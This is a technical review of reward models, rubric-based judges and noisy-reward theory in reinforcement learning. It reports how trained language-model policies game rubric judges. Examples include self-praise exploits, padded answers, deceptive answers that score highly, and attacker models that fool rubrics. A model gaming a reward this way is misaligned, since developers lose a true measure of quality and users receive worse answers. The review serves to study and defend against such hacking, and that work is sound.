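In simulation, Wu and colleagues trained the same policy with several rewards for 6,400 attempts on each of four groups of tasks. Training with eVTA0 raised success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On the longest tasks it added 10.8 points, while a hand-written reward added 2.2 and rewarding only the final outcome lowered success by 1.4. Training on Robometer's scores lowered success by 13.8 points. The researchers used one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

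The probability of success depends on the policy as well as the situation. If the robot in the example learned to grip firmly 90% of the time, its probability of success when its fingers close would rise from 0.6 to 0.84. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the reward model as the policy improved. They trained on a physical robot for two rounds, with 50 new attempts per task in each round. For comparison, they trained a reward model once on all 100 attempts and used it to train a policy. The table shows successes in 50 test trials.

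| Policy | Carrot from a moving conveyor | Shuttlecock onto another shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32 | 30 |
| After round 1 | 35 | 38 |
| After round 2 | 42 | 43 |
| Reward model trained once | 36 | 39 |

Most of the improvement came in unfamiliar conditions, such as a carrot placed farther away. With the carrot in its usual position, the starting policy had already succeeded in 24 of 25 trials. Updating the reward model seems to have helped, but a lead of four to six trials out of 50 is weak evidence. The physical experiment also did not include a policy trained only on final outcomes, so it does not show how much the scores for intermediate moments contributed.

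### What people still have to do

The three methods need different kinds of human work for a new task.

| Method | Labels needed for a new task | Physical test trials |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | None | 20 per policy and task |
| VLAW | Success or failure for each real attempt, 50 per type of task in each round | 50 per type of task |
| eVTA0 | Success or failure for each real attempt, 50 per task in each round | 50 per policy and task |

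RoboReward needs the least, but nothing in its training corrects the mistakes it makes on the new task. The labels used by VLAW and eVTA0 can correct such mistakes, as long as people label an attempt on the wrong drawer as a failure. Both methods also started from policies trained on demonstrations. VLAW used 25 per type of task, and eVTA0 used 20 or 60 per task. The "demonstration-free" in the title of the eVTA0 paper refers only to the reward model. With all three methods, someone still has to reset the objects after every real attempt, although VLAW's imagined attempts reduce the number of real ones it needs.

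All three groups confirmed their gains by counting successes in physical trials. People presumably judged these trials, since the robots had no success signal. Guo and colleagues wrote down what counted as success, such as a block resting on the other block and not on the table. None of the three papers describes keeping judges from knowing which policy they were watching. This precaution would matter most for borderline cases, such as a nearly closed circle. Luo and colleagues found the problem with the drawers by recording what the robot did when it failed. Counting successes alone would have missed it, because success did rise.

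## Open-ended answers graded against written criteria

Observation can settle which drawer a robot opened, but not whether an explanation of a medical condition is good. A reader can check the facts, but how much to include and how to phrase it are matters of judgement. Developers often have someone, usually a language model, list what a good answer to each question should contain. A judge then checks the answer for each item. If the judge is wrong, no later event reveals the mistake, and developers can check its judgement of quality only against another judgement.

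### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides for each criterion whether it applies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

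reward = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

Negative weights count at their absolute value. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. The answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, suggests asking a pharmacist, and names paracetamol as an alternative, but doesn't give a dose.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Correct verdict | Lenient judge |
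|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +4 | met | met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | +2 | met | met |
| Names an alternative and its maximum daily dose | +2 | not met | met |
| Contains a false medical claim | −2 | avoided | avoided |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |

Unlike a single overall score, grading by criteria shows a developer which ones an answer met. But the reward is still a proxy. In this example, false claims reduce it by 0.2 in total, however many there are, and covering one more item on the list adds at least that much back.

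### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it four times, changing only the subject and the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a common choice because it is cheap, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training reward, also graded the policy's answers. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from the judging and not from the rubric.

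On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

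exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Weak judge, start → end | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19% to 28% |

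Under the strong judge, the rate did not trend upward. Under the weak judge, most of the credit the policy was learning to earn by the end was undeserved according to the whole panel. This also happened with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because approval from a single panel model is enough to keep a criterion out of the count. The rate could also rise without any new exploitation. Once a policy has stopped improving, few new credits reflect real improvement, and a larger share come from borderline criteria on which the judge's verdict fluctuates. But these fluctuations alone would leave the training reward flat, and under the weak judge that reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

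Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, support the same interpretation. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the policies' answers.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The other policy peaked later and higher, and kept nearly all of its gain. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

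### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted them into three kinds, illustrated below with the ibuprofen question.

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts an answer that covers only some. Naming paracetamol without its maximum dose is an error of this kind.
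- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge infers something that the answer never states. The answer might say only to "be careful" with ibuprofen, and the judge credits it with explaining that the drug raises blood pressure.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one, for example that ibuprofen "can affect the heart".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty of judging against rubrics, not weaknesses specific to one model. The evidence is indirect because GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller version of it sorted them. The similar mix may partly reflect how those two models describe and sort errors.

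### When the rubric itself is the problem

A better judge reduces these errors, but it cannot correct for anything the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medicine using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

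The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy had learned to cover more of what the rubrics listed, but its answers had become worse in almost every other respect.

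The rubrics encouraged this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria against errors and other unwanted content. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble.

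Training raised the policy's success rate on the first type of criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on the second type fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate rose most for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any answer, from 26% to 60%. Specific factual statements carried half of the total weight, but the rate for them rose only from 21% to 34%.

These figures show that the changes happened together, not that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. On individual questions, answers that met more of the content criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher. Longer answers had more room for mistakes. A direct test would be to change the weights, or add criteria that penalize errors and padding, and then train again. The evolving penalties Baldo and colleagues used on their clinical counsellor worked in a similar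 way and improved the result.

The judges without the rubric also followed written criteria. Their instructions were to count false claims, to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness among other qualities. Some of their preference for the original model may come from these instructions. The preference was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. These judges never saw a rubric, so a likelier reason is that the policy's answers grew only 1.7 times longer on those questions.

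The two problems are separate, but a weak judge makes the second worse. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

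gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about three-quarters as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This works because the answers written with the rubric are a good, steady target. On medical questions, the panel gave the model 0.75 even before training when it could see the criteria. Without the criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. When the policy learns tricks that satisfy only the training judge, its answers stop getting closer to the ones written with the rubric.

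Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with up to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

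However, the measure shows only how close the policy has come to following the rubric, so it cannot detect flaws in the rubric itself. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but by then judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### How a policy finds a judge's bias

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a judge:

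training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature

The feature was a set of particular words, a fixed layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. A small policy was trained with each bias on two sets of tasks, one in instruction following and one in health. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept climbing while the clean judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

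The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On the instruction-following tasks, it began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues explain this order by how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of finding the feature in a good answer were 1.09 times the odds of finding it in a poor one for words, 0.86 times for layout and 0.53 times for self-praise. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon uses it often enough for the bonus to become the main influence on training. The same pattern held on the health tasks, though six runs is a small sample.

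The self-praise bonus did the most damage, lowering the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training with the clean judge raised it to 47.4. Such a loss might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has a similar bias. The experiment shows how policies find a bias, but because a bonus of 0.5 is large, it doesn't show how strong the biases of ordinary judges are.

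### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A rubric can also contain the wrong criteria, especially when a language model writes it, as is usual for large training sets. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions that call for a definite conclusion the supplied documents cannot support.

One task asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so the honest answer was that they gave no basis for one. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

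For each generated rubric, an attacking model read the criteria and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A judge scored this answer and a prepared honest one. A checker then compared the attack with a list of claims that the evidence did and did not permit. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the attack broke the list's rules and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. This happened on 8% of 150 tasks for the best rubric writer, Claude Opus 5, and on 26% for the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5 was also the attacker and the checker, which makes its first place harder to interpret.

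On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims were never exploited on these tasks, so a sound rubric is possible if its writer knows what an honest answer looks like. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but they still wrote exploitable rubrics for 22%, 36% and 49% of the difficult tasks.

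The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Qin and colleagues measured rates of 33%, 67% and 76% with three different checkers. The attacker could see the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually has to find a weakness by trial and error. The results are therefore evidence that the weaknesses exist, but they don't measure how soon a policy would find them.

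### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, the policy is trained against the same criteria throughout. Many criteria are also generic, such as "well organised", so one trick can raise scores on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step and calculates the reward from the rest. Within a step, it grades all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

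Suppose one answer beats another by 4 points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out. If the whole lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 4, it disappears on half of the steps. If it comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each, it disappears on one step in sixteen. The average lead is 2 points in both cases, but a lead spread across four criteria gives a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not an established explanation.

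GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference. The table shows the reference scores of an 8-billion-parameter policy on two benchmarks it was not trained on.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
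| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With smaller policies, the late scores improved by 0 to 5.3 points. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because too few remained to cover an answer's quality.

Dropout mainly slows the decline in score after the peak. On ResearchQA, the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the best late result with it. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot afford a reference judge to determine when to stop training. It costs almost nothing because it needs no extra calls to the judge.

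Random dropping works less well when a rubric contains overlapping criteria. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three on only one step in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears on half of the steps. Yang and colleagues report that this raised the reference score further in both subjects and at every policy size.

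### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the criteria as they are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair them before any policy trains on them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a generated rubric and repeats two steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The judge confirms that it gets full marks, and a separate check confirms the defect.
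2. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact.

In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital required only that the answer name Paris. The attacking answer named Paris but said it was in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checked for that error. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds bring no change.

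In the first test, on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics generated in one go. The rubrics hardly grew longer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a defective answer, so most of the gain depended on having an actual answer to test.

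They then trained three policies on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually by a small margin. For example, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on its rubrics had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.4% for the best competitor and 28.9% before training. RubricArmor still led after corrections for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But the researchers report final scores judged by GPT-4.1 and do not report how the training reward diverged from a reference score during training. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, so any defect it does not recognise would stay in the rubric.

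### Comparing with ranked reference answers

Even a careful list of criteria may miss what makes a joke or a short story good. *Tournament Style RL* uses comparisons instead of absolute scores. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. With eight references, an answer that beats six gets a reward of 0.75, and one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.125.

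The references never change, so the same text always receives the same reward, apart from noise in the judge's verdicts. *RRC* (2026) explains that if the judge instead compared an answer with the policy's other recent answers, the same text would receive less and less reward as the policy improved, and the training target would keep shifting.

*Tournament Style RL* produced clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. But comparing answers with references doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge favours flattery, a flattering answer can beat every reference. And once all of a policy's attempts beat all the references, they all receive a reward of 1, which leaves no differences for GRPO to use in training.

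*Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic conversation, measured how much comparing responses with a fixed reference answer delays reward hacking. When a reward model scored responses directly, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples. When the reward was the predicted probability of beating the reference, it began after about 4,000. If that probability follows the Bradley-Terry formula, it ranks responses exactly as the direct score does, but once a response scores above the reference, further increases in score add less and less reward. Raising the lead from 2 to 4 adds only 10 percentage points to the probability, so the model gains less from pushing an exploit further.

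### References that are also models

Apart from those blind comparisons, every reference evaluation described so far in these experiments used a language model as the grader, including HealthBench, where a model applied the physicians' criteria. Such a grader can make the same errors as the training judge, or errors that the policy learns to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies learned to write deceptive answers that scored highly even with strong judges that had not supplied their reward.

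Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages F1, an accuracy measure, over the criteria that experts passed and those they failed. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel meant to check it. Some of the exploitation that remained under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, and error rates can change once a policy has trained against a judge, as Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators.

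People can compare the final answers directly, at least on a small scale. In *RARE* (2026), which updates its rubrics during training, five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts without knowing which policy had written them. They preferred scripts from the policy trained with evolving rubrics to those from the policy trained with fixed ones, with a preference score of 70.8% (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 80.8%). Students can judge a pair of scripts by reading both, but clinicians would have to check long medical answers claim by claim to confirm that training had made them worse overall.

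## What a trajectory score can and cannot determine, in theory

Some uncertainty would remain even if clinicians could check every claim in every answer. A trajectory score is one number for a whole attempt, so it doesn't determine how much each step contributed. Tests of the scorer also have to use existing attempts, while training produces new ones. Mathematics can show which of these gaps are harmless and how much harm the others can cause.

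### Many step rewards, one total

Suppose an agent has to open a spreadsheet, enter a figure and save the file. It scores 1 if it saves and 0 if it closes the file without saving. The table shows three ways to divide these scores among the steps.

| Step | All at the end | Spread out | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the spreadsheet | 0 | 0.3 | −2 |
| Enter the figure | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Save the file | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
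| Or close it without saving | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |
| **Total if saved** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total if not saved** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Scores for whole attempts can never tell these three apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards give the same totals. Assign every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′:

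new reward = old reward + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(With discounting, Φ(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor.) Each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If both are zero, the total stays the same. In the "spread out" column, the potential is 0.3 after opening the spreadsheet and 0.6 after entering the figure. Even exact totals for every possible attempt don't fully determine how reward is divided among the steps, and they don't constrain the rewards for steps that no attempt can reach.

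Comparisons also leave a constant free for each task, because they fix only the differences between totals.

None of this changes which policy is best, because every attempt at a task gains or loses the same amount of reward. It can change how quickly an agent learns. With the misleading rewards, an agent that looked only one step ahead would never open the spreadsheet. GRPO uses only the total reward, so it is unaffected by how that total is divided among steps.

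### When the gaps change the best policy

Comparisons that show only which result is better, and not by how much, may not determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent can repair a server in two ways. The safe way always gives a partial repair. The risky way gives a full repair 60% of the time and an outage 40% of the time. If a full repair is worth 1 and an outage 0, the risky way is worth 0.6 on average. The safe way is therefore better if a partial repair is worth 0.9, but worse if it is worth 0.2. The three results rank in the same order in both cases, so comparing them can't determine which way is better.

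The Bradley-Terry formula can recover the size of the reward gaps between trajectories from how often people disagree, because people disagree less when the gap is larger. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on people's mistakes following the formula. For a chatbot writing a single response, the order alone identifies the best response. But training rarely reaches the best policy, and when a policy gets better on some prompts and worse on others, judging whether it improved overall requires the size of the gaps as well as the order.

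A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes, because its training comparisons could not include events that were impossible before. Rewards inferred from an expert's actions are even less certain, since those actions depend only on the average reward over what might happen next. Suppose an agent's messages arrive 90% of the time and bounce 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for bouncing averages 0.9, but so does a reward of 0 for arriving and 9 for bouncing. If half the messages bounce on a new network, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, the average under such a reward could be anything. Comparisons of whole attempts avoid this second problem because people judge arrivals and bounces separately.

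These results assume unlimited data. The gaps are wider with limited data, as in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where few comparisons came from the outer room.

### Assigning credit from one score

One score per attempt can teach a policy which steps help, but it takes many attempts. Suppose an attempt has T independent steps, each right half the time, and the score is the number of right steps. Getting the first step right adds 1 to the score, while the other steps add noise with a standard deviation of ½√(T − 1). For the first step's effect to be twice its standard error, the policy needs about 4(T − 1) attempts. That is 8 attempts for three steps and 252 for 64 steps, the average number of turns in the coding set-up that Zhang described.

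Potentials can reduce the noise without changing the goal. A natural potential is the current chance of success. In the earlier carrot example, this chance was 0.6 when the robot's fingers closed, then 0.9 with a firm grip or 0.3 with a loose one. A firm grip therefore adds 0.3 immediately, and success then adds 0.1. A loose grip subtracts 0.3, and failure then subtracts another 0.3. The totals are 0.4 and −0.6, which differ by 1, just as the final scores do. Mistakes in the estimated chances also cancel in the total, so they can slow learning but not change the best policy.

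Other step bonuses lack this protection. If opening the spreadsheet earned the agent 0.3 and closing it carried no penalty, the agent could earn more by repeatedly opening and closing it than by finishing the task.

### Hard tasks get the worst signal

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. If a share s of attempts succeed, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

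0.9s / [0.9s + 0.05(1 − s)]

| Attempts that succeed | Accepted attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |

The judge is equally accurate on successes and failures in every row. On hard tasks, failures are so common that the few failures the judge accepts outnumber the successes. With a success rate of 2%, 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. With a perfect judge, GRPO would learn nothing from these groups. This judge accepts at least one failure in 56% of them, and if it accepts exactly one, that failure gets an advantage of +3.87.

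Judges may also make more mistakes on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. If the judge in the example rejected 49% of successes and the success rate were 2%, only 17% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes.

Rejections are much more reliable than acceptances. In the 2% row, 99.8% of rejected attempts are failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds this asymmetry in practice and argues that training should not trust both verdicts equally. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

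A policy can still learn when most accepted attempts are failures, as long as the judge does not keep accepting the same failures. Suppose a policy starts at 2% success and, in each round, learns to imitate its accepted attempts perfectly.

| Success rate | Judge accepts a random 5% of failures | Judge always accepts the same 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| After round 1 | 27% | 27% |
| After round 2 | 87% | 25% |
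| After round 3 | 99% | 23% |

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures among the starting policy's attempts. If its mistakes are random, each round multiplies the odds of success by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05). If it always accepts the same failures, the first round removes all the others. The judge then accepts every remaining failure but still rejects 10% of the successes, so the success rate falls in later rounds. A test of the judge on the starting policy's attempts would find the same error rates in both cases.

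### How far a policy must move to fail completely

Now suppose that half of the starting policy's attempts succeed and the judge accepts them all. Another 1% are failures that it always accepts, and the remaining 49% are failures that it rejects. On these attempts, the judge has an accuracy of 99%, an AUC of 0.99, and a correlation of 0.98 with true success. *Correlated Proxies* uses this kind of correlation, measured under the starting policy, to define a proxy.

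Consider a new policy that produces only the wrongly accepted failures, in the same proportions as before. Each is now 100 times as likely as it was, and the logarithm of this ratio gives the KL divergence:

KL divergence = ln(1 / 0.01) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms.) The new policy earns the full reward but never succeeds, so the unchanged judge's accuracy falls from 99% to 0%. Average accuracy on the old attempts could not rule this out, because these failures counted for only 1% of that average.

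A distance of 4.6 nats is not large. Choosing the best of about 270 responses moves a policy just as far, and Gao and colleagues chose from as many as 60,000. A better judge extends the distance only slowly. Making wrongly accepted failures ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats, and even if they were one in a million attempts, the distance would be only 13.8 nats.

Training will not necessarily find such a policy, even though it exists. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. If every accepted attempt scores exactly 1, real and false successes keep their original ratio of 50 to 1, so at least 98% of accepted attempts are still real successes. On the hard task with fixed mistakes, the same reasoning gives only 27%. The protection also depends on equal scores. If false successes scored just 0.05 higher, R1's KL weight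 of 0.001 would multiply their ratio to real successes by e^50.

Without a penalty, the outcome depends on how training proceeds. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts from an idealised analysis of GRPO that when several solutions are equally good, the one most common at the start takes over. If this extends to failures that the judge always accepts, one stereotyped false success could displace thousands of different correct solutions that are each rarer.

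Chance also affects whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics problems with the same kind of judge. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and these had taken over within about 170 steps.

### Random mistakes

When mistakes are random, the theory is much more favourable. Successes then outscore failures by J = 1 − a − b on average, where a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the share of failures, p, changes at the rate

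dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p keeps falling towards zero. At J = 0 learning stops, and if J is negative, failures take over. The size of J affects only the speed. The formula requires at least an occasional success, because p cannot change if it is exactly 1.

Experiments with a small model writing Python programs confirmed the change of direction at J = 0. But real training stops after a limited time, so speed matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 20.8 with no errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

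### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, it seems possible to correct for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for computer-use agents. If r is the true result (0 or 1) and v is the judge's verdict, the average verdict is

average of v = a + (1 − a − b) r

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

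corrected reward = (v − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the scorer accepts 5% of failures (a = 0.05) and rejects 10% of successes (b = 0.10), the corrected reward is 1.118 for an accepted attempt and −0.059 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1 for a success and 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0 for a failure. The correction therefore gives the right reward on average, as long as the error rates are accurate.

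The judge was a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that received only the instruction and the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system. They trained the agent with PPO on the remaining tasks and on task descriptions from three public datasets. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks solved.

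| Training reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Judge's verdict, one policy for all systems | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected reward, one policy for all systems | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Judge's verdict, one policy per system | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected reward, one policy per system | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The correction added 5.1 points on average with separate policies and 1.6 points with a shared one, although in theory it should matter less with separate policies. Each separate policy has a single a and b, so the correction subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another. PPO measures results against an expected score, so the subtraction cancels out. The division makes every update larger by the same factor, much like a higher learning rate. With a shared policy, the correction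 can also change the balance between the three systems.

Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, but say that the scale of rewards can affect PPO's stability. That may explain the gain. The gain may also be due to chance, since they report one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

GRPO removes the correction entirely. Subtracting a lowers every score and the group mean equally. Dividing by 1 − a − b, if it is positive, shrinks or stretches the scores and their standard deviation by the same factor:

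(corrected reward − corrected mean) / corrected standard deviation = (v − mean) / standard deviation

In a group of eight attempts with three accepted, each accepted attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77, with or without the correction. Gupta and Joshi therefore note that a correction has to come after group normalisation. One such method helped when a checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but it failed when the wrong labels matched the model's typical errors, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

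### When mistakes depend on behaviour

The correction also assumes that a and b stay the same as the policy changes. This assumption fails for the policy that produces only wrongly accepted failures, where the false positive rate is 100%. Every attempt receives the corrected reward for acceptance although none succeeds, because a formula that uses only the verdict cannot distinguish a real success from a false one.

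Sumyk and Kosovan recognise that error rates may shift during training, and there is some evidence that they do. In one result cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier detected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Training against the verifier, which that test did not involve, could make the shift larger.

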